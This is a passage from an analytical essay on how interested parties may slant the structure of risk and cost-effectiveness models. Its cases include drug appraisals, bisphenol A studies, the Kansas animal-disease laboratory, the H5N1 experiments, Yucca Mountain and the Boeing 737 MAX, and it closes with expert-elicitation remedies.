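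Comparing several models of one drug comes closer to separating the two. *Analytic choices in economic models of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis* (Drummond, Barbieri and Wong, 2005) examined four models of infliximab. The manufacturer's model and one from the published literature gave costs of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Of the other two, both by an independent academic group, one gave £50,000 to £60,000 and the other more than £100,000.

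Drummond and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the structure of the models, the point at which patients would receive infliximab, and the formula for turning a disability score into QALYs. The point of treatment is also a structural choice, because people with rheumatoid arthritis try one drug after another, and a drug's place in the sequence determines what it replaces and how ill the patients are by then. The formula is closer to a parameter. When Drummond and colleagues adjusted for some of the differences in inputs, some of the estimates moved closer together, but structure and key assumptions still had a major effect.

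This comparison is the best support in health economics for the claim that a model's structure affects its results more than its input numbers do, but it covers only one drug. Its explanation is also a judgment rather than a measurement. An earlier paper with the same title, Barbieri, Drummond and Wong (2003), compared three infliximab models and attributed their differences to the drug's place in the treatment sequence and its assumed long-term effect. Sponsorship also cannot explain why the results of the academic group's own two models differ by a factor of nearly two.

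Within a single model, the choice of how to extrapolate survival beyond the trial data can more than double the estimated cost of a treatment's benefit. *Cost-Effectiveness of Olaratumab in Combination with Doxorubicin* assesses a treatment for soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, in the United States. The last death in the treated group occurred 32 months into the trial, and the modellers had to make assumptions about survival after that. Depending on those assumptions, the cost per year of life gained ranged from $78,669 to $171,593. The lowest figure came from letting the drug's benefit fade over the four years after month 32, and the highest from describing survival with a Weibull curve, a standard statistical shape. Two other standard curves gave $121,725 and $165,839. Switching to a blinded independent review to determine when tumours grew back changed the result by less than 0.1%.

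That last comparison slightly overstates the importance of structure, because the modellers could have changed numbers that matter more than when the tumours grew. But varying the assumptions about what happens after the trial across their full range more than doubled the result. The choice among the three standard curves alone changed it by a factor of 1.4, and a reviewer might have had trouble calling any of them wrong. In Canadian guidance on extrapolation, Coyle, Haines and Lee warn that even minor changes to the extrapolation can reverse a decision, because companies often set or negotiate a drug's price so that the drug only just counts as good value.

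Evaluations of shingles vaccines provide good evidence on the other side. *Sponsorship bias in base-case values and uncertainty bounds of health economic evaluations* (2018) compared ten industry-funded evaluations with eleven others. Both groups used the same data sources, but the industry-funded modellers assumed that protection lasted longer and that more shingles patients would develop lasting nerve pain. They also tended to assume that shingles did more harm to quality of life. Their cost-effectiveness ratios were lower even though they assumed similar or higher vaccine prices.

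The industry-funded modellers also allowed for less uncertainty about how long protection lasts, which makes a favourable result look safer. Even so, the two groups scored equally well on the standard checklists for judging such studies. Premise 4 says that reviewers notice distorted numbers more readily than slanted structures, and here the numbers went unnoticed too. (The duration of protection is admittedly a borderline case. It enters the model as a number, but beyond the end of the trials it is an extrapolation.)

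None of these comparisons measures how much of the gap comes from structure and how much from parameters. Measuring that would require running the company's numbers through the independent group's structure and the group's numbers through the company's, then comparing the results with the two originals. If swapping the structures closed most of the gap, structure would explain most of it. This test needs two models that accept the same inputs, a requirement that the researchers who compared the seven analyses of the ammonia store could not meet.

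### Other explanations for the gap

Companies may submit low cost-effectiveness ratios because they have good products, which is a serious objection to reviews that compare sponsored studies of some treatments with independent studies of others. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* covers 150 studies, 44 of them industry-funded. The industry-funded studies were about 2.6 times as likely to be cost-minimisation analyses, which assume that two treatments work equally well and compare only their costs. This choice of structure appears to be associated with funding, but the two groups also assessed different kinds of technology, and a company with a cheaper version of an existing drug might have a sound reason to choose this method.

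This explanation fits the evidence on statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, less well. According to *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, every company-sponsored study concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value compared with the alternatives, including competitors' statins. Rival companies' statins can't all be the best value, although different statins may suit different patients. The explanation doesn't apply to the paired comparisons from NICE and Canada, because both sides assessed the same product.

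Companies may also know more than the independent groups. They ran the trials and hold data on individual patients, which Saluja and colleagues doubt they would ever give to reviewers who wanted to build their own models. This private information could justify a lower ratio. It should sometimes justify a higher one too, although a company might never submit a drug whose private data looked bad, so the submissions would be mostly drugs with favourable data. However, the two sides in the NICE appraisals often used the same published studies, and the shingles evaluations differed even though they used the same sources.

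A third possibility concerns the independent groups, which often see the company's model before they form a view. In NICE's early appraisals, the company and the independent group prepared their estimates at the same time. *Clinical similarity in cost-comparison evaluations* describes the current process, in which independent academic groups critique the company's submission. In the appraisal reported in *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer*, the company did not make its model public, and the independent group tested the model by changing its assumptions and parameters.

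Reviewers who start from the company's model could bias the comparison either way. They may accept framing they would never have chosen themselves, which narrows the gap between their estimates and the company's. Or they may look only for errors that favour the drug, which widens the gap through the same selective checking as when a modelling team rechecks only alarming results. In Canada the panel's low estimate was sometimes below the company's figure, so not all of its corrections went against the company. But a low estimate is meant to favour the drug, so this is only modest evidence against one-sided checking.

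The independent groups aren't entirely disinterested either. NICE commissions them through the health service that will pay for the treatment, so some of the gap may come from their caution rather than the companies' optimism. Saluja and colleagues think this unlikely in Canada, where the panels were independent of both payers and manufacturers and changed members between submissions. But they accept that nobody knows the correct ratio, so neither side's figures can be checked against it.

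NICE's committees increasingly side with the independent groups. The ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) reports that 55% of decisions in 2023–2024 and 70% in 2024–2025 were based on a ratio closer to the independent group's than to the company's. The ABPI represents the companies and has an interest in showing that NICE is strict. If its figures are right, a company can expect the committee to choose a higher ratio than the one it submits, which gives it a reason to submit a low one. Some of the gap between company and independent estimates may therefore be a bargaining margin that neither side takes literally.

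### The choice of rat

The choice of test animal can decide the result of a toxicology study, as with the oestrogen-insensitive rats used in research on bisphenol A, a component of plastics. *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A* reports that more than 90% of government-funded low-dose studies found significant effects, while no industry-funded study did. In 31 publications, the effects appeared at doses below 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, the level presumed safe.

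The same review reports that some industry-funded studies ignored the results of their positive controls, the groups of animals given a substance already known to cause the effect. If those animals show no effect, the experiment couldn't have detected one from bisphenol A either, so its negative result means very little. Every measurement in such a study can still be accurate, just as every probability can be accurate in a fault tree that lacks a branch.

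These counts don't measure how much of the difference between funders comes from the choice of rat strain. That would require comparing industry-funded and government-funded studies that used the same responsive strain. Others could at least identify and criticise the choice of strain, which Chauhan and colleagues could not do for the choices made in most of the drug models.

According to critics, the manufacturers discounted the low-dose findings because no industry-funded study had reproduced them. Vom Saal (2005), in *Low-dose BPA*, accused the plastics manufacturers' association of borrowing the tobacco industry's "sound science" strategy. He was a leading advocate of the low-dose findings and no more neutral than the association. A better defence of the industry's studies than their number was that some followed Good Laboratory Practice, standards for how laboratories plan, conduct and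 record safety tests. Food regulators in the United States and Europe gave special prominence to two industry-funded studies that met these standards, and much less weight to the many government-funded studies that didn't. The standards make it harder to falsify or lose data, but a laboratory can meet them fully while using rats that barely respond to oestrogen.

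## Four disputed risk assessments

Comparing many sponsored models can reveal a bias, but it seldom shows how the bias got into any one model. Individual disputes are better documented, because review panels, courts and accident investigators publish their findings. The interested parties in these four cases were a government department that had already chosen its site, two groups of scientists who disagreed over an experiment, a regulator, and an aircraft manufacturer.

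### An animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. The United States has been free of it since 1929, and since 1937 the law has barred the live virus from the mainland unless the agriculture secretary allows it. The US Department of Homeland Security planned to replace its ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island, with a new one in Manhattan, Kansas. About a tenth of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the Kansas site.

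The department chose Kansas for the laboratory in January 2009. Congress's auditors had criticised the department's analysis of the risks, so Congress required a new assessment and an independent review by the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The department couldn't spend money on construction until the review was complete, so its building funds depended on an assessment it was producing itself. Kansas wanted the laboratory too. Agri-Pulse (2012) reported that the state's governor and both its senators issued a joint statement when the second review came out.

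In its first assessment, in 2010, the department concluded that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of someone introducing the disease from elsewhere. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, from its 2010 review, rejected this conclusion on two grounds. The department had never estimated the risk from elsewhere, so it had no basis for the comparison. It also hadn't combined its estimates across all the escape pathways and the laboratory's expected life of 50 years. When the reviewers did so, they found a nearly 70% chance of an escape that caused an infection outside, which would cost $9 billion to $50 billion.

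The reviewers therefore calculated the 70% figure from the department's own estimates. They got from "extremely low risk" to "more likely than not" by changing only the time period and the way of combining pathways, without altering any parameter. They thought the true risk could be higher still, because the department had ignored the daily washing of animal pens, which throws virus into the air, and the university's veterinary clinics next door.

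Congress then required a revised assessment that covered all 50 years and described how to reduce the risks significantly. The department delivered it in February 2012, estimating the chance of an accidental release at 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year. The earlier estimate of 70% over 50 years is about 2.4% a year, so the estimated yearly chance fell by a factor of about 1,100. The fall would be larger on a like-for-like basis, because the first estimate was for an infection outside the laboratory and the second was for a release, which might infect nothing.

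The main sources of risk had also changed. The 70% came from two everyday pathways, in which virus left the building on contaminated objects or in the airways of unmasked workers. In the new assessment, earthquakes and tornadoes accounted for nearly all of the 0.11%. Ron Trewyn, vice president for research at Kansas State University, told the radio station KBIA that the chance was 0.008% without them. The yearly estimate for everyday accidents alone had therefore fallen by a factor of about 15,000.

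### How much of the fall came from the design

The Department of Homeland Security explained that it had made the laboratory safer. The design was 15% complete in 2010 and 65% complete by 2012. The department said the new design had fully redundant systems for handling exhaust air and waste, and containment areas that could withstand tornadoes to a standard similar to the nuclear industry's. The 2010 reviewers had worried that the designers were leaving out a second set of air filters to save money. The improvements were real, and the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* found that the new plans had dealt with its earlier concerns about the design.

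However, these improvements can't explain much of the fall. Most of the original risk came from contaminated objects and unmasked workers, and extra air filters don't remove virus from a worker's boots. The calculation also barely accounted for the tornado protection. *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, from the National Research Council's second review, found that the department's analysts hadn't properly allowed for the building's strength when they estimated releases from tornadoes and earthquakes.

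A new rule on masks falls between a safety improvement and a modelling choice. The revised assessment assumed that everyone working with infected animals would always wear an N95 respirator. In the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012), the reviewers suspected that the department had introduced the rule because the 2010 assessment attributed about half of the 70% to workers without masks. It is proper to respond to an assessment by addressing its largest risks, provided the measure works. But researchers at several other institutes had considered masks for this virus and found them unnecessary, and the evidence for the assumed protection was poor. The department's analysts expected masks to fail 2.5% of the time, but the study they cited, of workers in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, found a failure rate of around 75%.

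Even perfect masks would have removed only about half of the original risk, leaving a chance of somewhere between 35% and 45% over 50 years. Most of the fall must have come from other changes, and the reviewers found plenty of candidates in the model:

- The analysts treated all events as independent.
- In at least one pathway, they assumed that staff would make errors several times less often than similarly skilled workers elsewhere.
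- They omitted some pathways for human error, and left power failures and leaks outside the containment area out of the event trees.
- They treated equipment as either working perfectly or not working at all, which excluded a filter that had partly failed without setting off an alarm.
- For routine laboratory procedures, they assumed a concentration of virus at least 100 times too low.

The list mixes structural choices with parameters, and the reviewers didn't single out structure as the main problem. They found the assessment's methods generally acceptable but some of its assumptions unacceptable. They warned that if several values were each ten times too low, multiplying them would shrink the result enormously. They also noted that the analysts sometimes chose the inputs that gave the lowest risk, even though other data indicated a higher one. They thought the list of 142 accidents was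 nearly complete but weren't confident that it covered every critical escape route. Nobody reran the model with one correction at a time, so we don't know how much of the fall came from structure rather than parameters. The reviewers had four months, checked only a sample of the event trees, and had no mandate to produce their own estimate.

### Signs of motive in Kansas

The department's largest mistake raised its risk estimate, so it is unlikely that the department slanted every choice towards a low one. For earthquakes, the analysts used a slow type of ground motion that matters little to a low building. According to the National Research Council, this made the probability of damaging shaking about 20 times too high. Correcting the mistake would have lowered the 0.11% estimate further.

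One suspicious-looking omission may have been a mistake rather than a motivated choice. Congress had asked for the overall risk from the most dangerous pathogens, those that need the highest level of containment. The department assessed only the risks of working with large infected animals, leaving out everything else staff would do in the containment rooms. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Biosafety Level 4 Assessment* (2012) reports that the department had misunderstood the earlier reviewers' advice.

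The second review called the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the laboratory's risks. Individual members were blunter, and KCUR's *Report Slams NBAF Risk Assessment* (2012) quoted the verdict "Not trustworthy". The department correctly pointed out that the reviewers had also called the assessment a substantial improvement and the building plans sound. Trewyn argued in defence that the earlier method had inflated the risk. He may be partly right, since the reviewers never endorsed 70% as the true figure.

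The evidence of motive is moderate. The department had an obvious stake, and its estimate fell sharply after an unwelcome result, a drop that the laboratory's design can't fully explain. But no published document shows that anyone chose an assumption for its effect, and Congress had asked how the department would reduce the risk. Analysts answering that question might credit planned safeguards too generously without meaning to mislead anyone. They assumed, for example, that authorities would have much better plans for detecting and containing an outbreak by 2020, when the laboratory was due to open.

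### Two estimates for the same influenza experiments

In the Kansas dispute, one party produced the estimates and a disinterested panel criticised them. In the dispute over influenza research, both sides produced estimates and both had taken a public position.

The experiments altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one of the teams. In January 2012 he and 38 other researchers agreed to pause the work for 60 days, but they didn't end the pause until a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The US government paused new funding for such work in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The two sides published their estimates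 a few months after the funding pause began.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) argued against the experiments in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and submitted the article to the US advisory board reviewing the policy. Neither had a laboratory at stake, but Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, had already predicted in print that a proper assessment would find the risks unjustifiable. Both he and Fouchier, whose research depended on the opposite conclusion, meet the definition of an interested party.

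Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection starts a pandemic. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) gives the corrected estimate, a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of killing between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. On average, that is 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (2015) that an infection in his laboratory would occur less than once in a million years.

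| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Accident record | US high-containment laboratories, including infections with microbes other than viruses | Virus infections only, of which US laboratories had reported none from 2004 to 2010 |
| Safeguards | Those of the laboratories in the record | The extra precautions at his own laboratory |
| An infection occurs | About once in 500 laboratory-years | Less than once in a million years |
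| The infection spreads | 5% to 60% of infections start a pandemic | Far less likely, giving onward transmission about once in 33 billion years |

The American totals imply the figure of once in 500 laboratory-years, since 5% of 0.2% is 0.01%. The two sides' estimates therefore differed by a factor of at least 2,000 before either side considered whether the virus would spread.

### Which accidents and safeguards to count

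The first disagreement was over which accidents were relevant. Fouchier had a reasonable argument for counting only viruses, because we learn little about influenza from a bacterium that infects a laboratory worker through a cut. But a narrower category contains fewer events. His contained none, which doesn't mean the rate is zero. In their reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) noted that when nobody has seen an event in $N$ laboratory-years, the true rate could be anywhere between zero and about $3/N$. If the rate were $3/N$, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. For example, 2,000 laboratory-years without an infection are compatible with a rate of 0.15% a year, or about once in 670 years.

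They also objected to the boundaries of the record. A purely American record left out infections among workers in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan. Many infections also go unreported. And because people with access to a laboratory spend very different amounts of time in it, counting people can make the work look safer than counting hours does. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"*, preferred the record of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had three known infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year (2,000 hours). Multiplying it by their 5% to 60% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic gives a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per worker per year.

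The second disagreement was over safeguards. Fouchier's staff worked in pairs and wore masks, and his laboratory kept the experiments inside sealed cabinets and vaccinated everyone against the strain. An average over other laboratories can't reflect these precautions, so he was right to want credit for them. But his critics disputed his claim about how much they improved safety, and a record with no infections can't show how many the extra precautions prevented. The laboratories in the American record had their own safeguards, so he should get credit only for the difference between their precautions and his.

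The largest gap was in the later steps. The biochemist Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, supported the American authors on this point. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) compared their estimate of a 5% to 60% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic with two others, of 5% to 15% and 1% to 30%, and used 10% as an illustration. Klotz also complained that Fouchier never addressed his calculation of how many deaths to expect even if infections were as rare as Fouchier claimed. With one infection in a million years, a 10% chance that it leads to a pandemic and 140 million deaths in a pandemic, the average is 14 deaths a year, which is far below the American authors' range but not negligible for one laboratory.

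Ord and colleagues' argument implies that any realistic chance of a flaw in the reasoning would matter more than an estimate as low as once in 33 billion years.

Fouchier (2015) answered that Dutch and American government inspectors had audited his facility, and that most of the objections would apply equally to research on natural pathogens. With the second argument he changed the baseline, implying that a society that already accepts laboratory work on dangerous natural viruses has no reason to single out his. This is a fair demand for consistency, but it doesn't show that his estimate was right, and an altered virus that spreads more easily may do more harm if it escapes.

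This case is weak evidence that either side's choices were motivated. Each side made choices that suited its position but could defend them on technical grounds, and a virologist would probably rate his own laboratory as safer than average even if no policy were at stake. We can't tell whether Fouchier would still have restricted the record to viruses if it had contained three virus infections and no bacterial ones. Because the choices were public, each side could find the other's and recalculate. This would have been much harder for readers who saw only one estimate.

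### The time limit at Yucca Mountain

The Department of Energy wanted to bury spent nuclear fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The dispute was over a single boundary condition, which was how far into the future the department had to show that people nearby would be safe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set that limit.

In 1992 Congress told the EPA to base its radiation standard on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's 1995 report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*, found no scientific reason to end the assessment at 10,000 years. The Academy expected the greatest risk to come later, perhaps after tens or hundreds of thousands of years, and thought the geology was stable enough to support an assessment over about a million years. It advised the EPA to apply the standard at the time of peak risk.

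The EPA nevertheless chose 10,000 years in its 2001 rule. For that period, the rule limited the most exposed neighbour to 15 millirem of radiation a year, a small fraction of what Americans receive from natural sources. The Energy Department also had to calculate the later peak dose and publish it in an environmental statement, but no limit applied to it.

The cut-off mattered because the department expected nearly all of the metal waste containers to resist corrosion for more than 10,000 years, so a test that stopped there was mostly a test of the containers. The department's 2002 environmental statement projected doses far below the limit in the first 10,000 years, but a peak well above 15 millirem several hundred thousand years later. The repository could pass or fail the same dose limit depending on the period assessed, even with the same model and parameters.

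The EPA had a respectable defence. It had used a 10,000-year period in its 1985 general standard for this kind of waste, long before these results, and again for a repository in New Mexico. It also argued that projections over much longer periods were too uncertain to be a basis for licensing. The Academy itself had acknowledged that choosing the period involved policy as well as science.

Nevada and several environmental groups sued. In July 2004, in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 10,000-year limit because Congress had required a standard consistent with the Academy's advice and the EPA had rejected that advice. The judges didn't find that 10,000 years was unsafe, or that the agency had chosen it to help the repository pass.

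After the ruling, the dispute shifted from the compliance period to the dose limit. In 2005 the EPA proposed to keep the limit at 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and allow 350 millirem from then until a million years. Its final rule, in 2008, lowered the later limit to 100 millirem. An agency that wanted the repository to pass could have offset the longer period by loosening the limit. But the Energy Department's 2008 licence application predicted a peak dose below even the 15-millirem limit. The department's estimate had fallen substantially since 2002, and explaining why would require separating the effects of design changes from those of modelling changes, as in Kansas. The government moved to withdraw the application in 2010.

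The evidence of motive here is weak. The EPA was not responsible for building the repository, although it was part of a government committed to the site, and the precedent it followed predated the dispute. But by 2001 it knew that the highest doses would occur outside the period it chose. Nevada's motive is much easier to see, but the case for a longer period was sound regardless of who made it.

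### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and relied on one sensor at a time although the aircraft had two.

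Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the new aircraft similar to older 737s, because airlines wanted to avoid sending pilots to a simulator for extra training. According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed such training.

In aircraft certification, engineers classify each failure by its effects. A "catastrophic" failure must be extremely improbable, about one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The requirements for a "major" failure are much weaker. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, so the rules allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. The classification depended on three choices about what to include in the assessment.

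| Part of the assessment | What Boeing assumed or tested | What happened in the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Combined failures | The stabiliser moved by itself, without the faulty sensor reading that would cause it | The bad reading also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings |
| Repeated activation | Pilots would correct the aircraft's trim after each activation, so repetition would add little danger | On the Indonesian flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times |
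| Pilot response | Pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds | Both crews struggled to identify and control the problem amid the other warnings |

The US National Transportation Safety Board described the first of these omissions in September 2019. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that caused it, so the test pilots never faced all the warnings at once. This is the same kind of mistake as in the example of the fuel tank's shared float. The sensor failure caused the emergency and made it harder for the crew to respond, but Boeing assessed their response as if nothing else had gone wrong.

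Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee agreed with part of Boeing's defence. In its final report (2019), it found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. It concluded that those assumptions, together with an incomplete review of the combined warnings, had led Boeing to consider a single sensor acceptable. Pilots could also sometimes overcome the fault. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, switched off the automatic stabiliser control and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit.

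The regulator had trouble seeing the whole system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. A reviewer could read each part without finding an obviously false number. This case is better evidence than the other three that a structural flaw can escape review, because the reviewers' approval let the aircraft fly.

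The 737 MAX case also has the strongest documentary evidence. According to the House committee, minutes of a 2013 meeting show that Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in writing whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The committee also found records showing that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who decided on pilot training. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury later acquitted him.

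These records are strong evidence that commercial interests influenced how Boeing described MCAS, but weaker evidence that they influenced the hazard assessment. No published document shows that the engineers left the extra warnings out of the simulator to avoid a worse classification. They may simply have tested the function they had designed and followed the usual assumptions about pilots. But the engineer's question and the test pilot's result show that some people at Boeing knew of the danger, so a failure to foresee it can't fully explain the omission.

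### What cases can't tell us

Case records are good evidence of how a choice changed a result and of the order in which events happened. They show that an "extremely low risk" became a likely outbreak when added up over 50 years, and that the EPA had the Academy's advice before it chose its time limit. Some also include a document giving a commercial reason for a choice, which no statistical comparison of models can provide.

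These four cases can't show how often interested parties slant a model's structure, because they came to light through disputes and disasters. Congress ordered reviews of the Kansas laboratory because the plan was already controversial, and investigators read Boeing's emails because two aircraft had crashed. Other manufacturers may have made equally poor assumptions about a sensor that never failed, and nobody has searched their files. It is also hard to judge from these cases how well reviewers catch structural choices. Someone eventually noticed the choice in all four, but a choice that nobody noticed wouldn't have led to a dispute to study.

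Hindsight also makes it harder to judge a risk assessment fairly after an accident. Investigators of the 737 MAX knew which combination of failures to look for, while Boeing's engineers and the regulator had to pick it out from thousands. Estimating how common motivated structural choices are would require a random sample of risk assessments, examined by people who didn't know how each project turned out or who paid for the assessment.

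## Which bias remedies reach a model's structure

Most remedies for biased judgment in risk analysis deal with the probabilities that experts supply. Someone has usually settled the hazard list and drawn the fault tree before the experts start estimating, so the remedies can remove all bias from the estimates without correcting any omissions from the list or the tree.

At the invented waterworks, maintenance crews opening pressurised pipes cause most of the 0.00113 chlorine releases a year. Suppose the company's engineers leave maintenance out and ask a panel how often the other two pathways, a leak and a torn hose, lead to a release. The experts are honest and well informed, and their answers, 0.0001 and 0.00003, are both correct. The total is the same low 0.00013 as before.

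### Correct answers about an incomplete list

| Remedy | When it acts | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of interest | When someone picks the panel | Keeps out an expert employed by the hose manufacturer |
| Calibration training | Before the experts answer | Gives more realistic ranges for the leak and the hose |
| Scoring rules | While they answer | Rewards them for stating what they believe |
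| Weighting by test performance | After they answer | Gives better judges more influence |
| Combining several experts | After they answer | Lets individual errors partly cancel |

An expert is well calibrated if, among the events he calls 10% likely, about 10% happen. Most people are overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that early tools for correcting this had limited success. Experts are less overconfident, though, when the analyst names a value and asks how likely the true figure is to exceed it than when he names a percentage and asks for the value. Suppose the waterworks experts widen their ranges and say each frequency could be three times their estimate. If both were that high, the total would be 0.00039, still only about a third of the true figure.

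A scoring rule penalises experts according to what later happens, in such a way that they do best on average by saying what they really think. Under the quadratic rule the penalty is $(r - x)^2$, where $r$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is $p$ but states $r$ can expect a penalty of

$$p(1 - p) + (r - p)^2$$

The last term is the penalty for dishonesty. An expert who believes a probability is 0.5 but reports 0.4 adds 0.01 to the penalty. One who believes the chance of a chlorine release this year is 0.00113 but reports 0.00013 adds only one in a million, which won't deter anybody. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call the evidence on scoring rules mixed, largely because the rules penalise wrong predictions so little. Even so, when they wrote in 2015, scoring rules were the only one of the usual remedies for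 motivational bias that anyone had tested. Scoring rules also can't penalise the panel for leaving a question about maintenance unanswered if nobody asked it.

Analysts also use imaginary bets. An expert names a value that he thinks is as likely to be too high as too low, and the analyst offers him the same prize for betting on either side of it. Most experts prefer one side, and are then easily persuaded to adjust the value until they have no preference. This corrects an estimate the expert has slanted, but it works only for quantities he has been asked to estimate.

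Analysts who weight experts by performance give more weight to those who do better on test questions with known answers. Whatever the weights, a weighted average lies between the lowest and highest answers. If every expert's total for the two pathways lies between 0.0001 and 0.0002, no weighting will produce 0.00113. The test questions are usually about quantities, so a high score is not much evidence that an expert would notice a missing branch. Combining experts' judgements has the same limit, and discussion can make the result worse, because groups tend to polarise and may reinforce their members' wishful thinking.

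Declarations of interest are the only remedy in the table that directly addresses motive. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt assume that organisations can deal with the most obvious motivational biases by choosing carefully who supplies the judgments. But at the waterworks, the engineers who drew the tree had a stake in the result and the panel didn't, so a declaration covering only the panel would miss the engineers' interest. Even if the engineers declared it, readers might become suspicious of the tree but still wouldn't know which pathway was missing.

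### Biases at each step of modelling

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt sort biases by the modelling step where they occur. These are the motivational biases at the steps most relevant here, with their suggested remedies.

| Step | Motivational biases | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Defining variables and events | Confirmation bias | Prompts for missing events, group work, stimulating creativity |
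| Assessing probabilities | Desirability biases, emotional reactions to an outcome | Training, several experts, imaginary bets, asking how the opposite could happen |
| Combining probabilities | Desirability biases | Balanced groups, a mix of individual and group questioning |
| Identifying the options in a decision | Desirability of options, emotional reactions | Prompts, working from objectives, group work |

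Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list only one motivational bias, confirmation bias, at the stage where analysts define events. The desire for a particular result appears in their tables only later, when experts supply probabilities. But a company's wish for a licence can probably distort its fault tree as well as its estimated failure rates. In the same tables, they note that people identifying the options in a decision may exclude competitors to a favourite, and an analyst could presumably leave out a pathway for the same reason. They also note that research on how people generate events is rather limited, which may explain the gap in their tables.

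The remedies at the first step suit people who have forgotten something. Prompts and categories help a tired engineer remember the maintenance crew, and people who write down ideas alone before pooling them produce better and more varied lists than people who brainstorm together. Reminders don't help with an engineer who left maintenance out because including it would get the application rejected. Group work may still constrain him, because once a colleague has added maintenance to the group's list, he has to argue for removing it. That effect would depend on having people with other interests present, so it would be weaker if everyone in the room works for the same company.

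Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all motivational biases hard to correct, whereas logic or a better question can fix many cognitive ones. They found only anecdotal evidence on the desire to favour an option. No remedy for slanted structure has been proven, and most remedies for slanted numbers are unproven too.

### Expert procedures that question the model

Some work with experts does reach a model's structure, and the best-developed example comes from earthquakes. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, produced differing studies of seismic hazard. According to the NRC, the studies differed more in how they engaged experts than in their technical input. In the mid-1990s the two bodies and the Department of Energy sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a common procedure. The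 NRC now recommends that procedure for new seismic hazard models.

In a SSHAC study, experts evaluate the available data, models and methods, then build a model meant to represent the full range of technically defensible interpretations. They put competing interpretations on separate branches of a logic tree and give each a weight. In an invented example, one model of how shaking fades with distance predicts damaging shaking at a plant once in 10,000 years, and another predicts it four times. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined estimate is 1.9 times in 10,000 years. An analyst who used only the favourable model would have reported about half that, and readers would not have known from the report that another model existed.

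The SSHAC procedure is a remedy for bias in a model's structure, but someone still decides which parts of the problem it covers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that analysts have applied it for more than 15 years to the sources of earthquakes and to ground motion. But they often calculated site response, the effect of the soil beneath the plant on the shaking, outside the procedure, without systematically evaluating the alternative models. Even a perfect SSHAC study covers only earthquakes, so it can't help a plant whose main danger is flooding.

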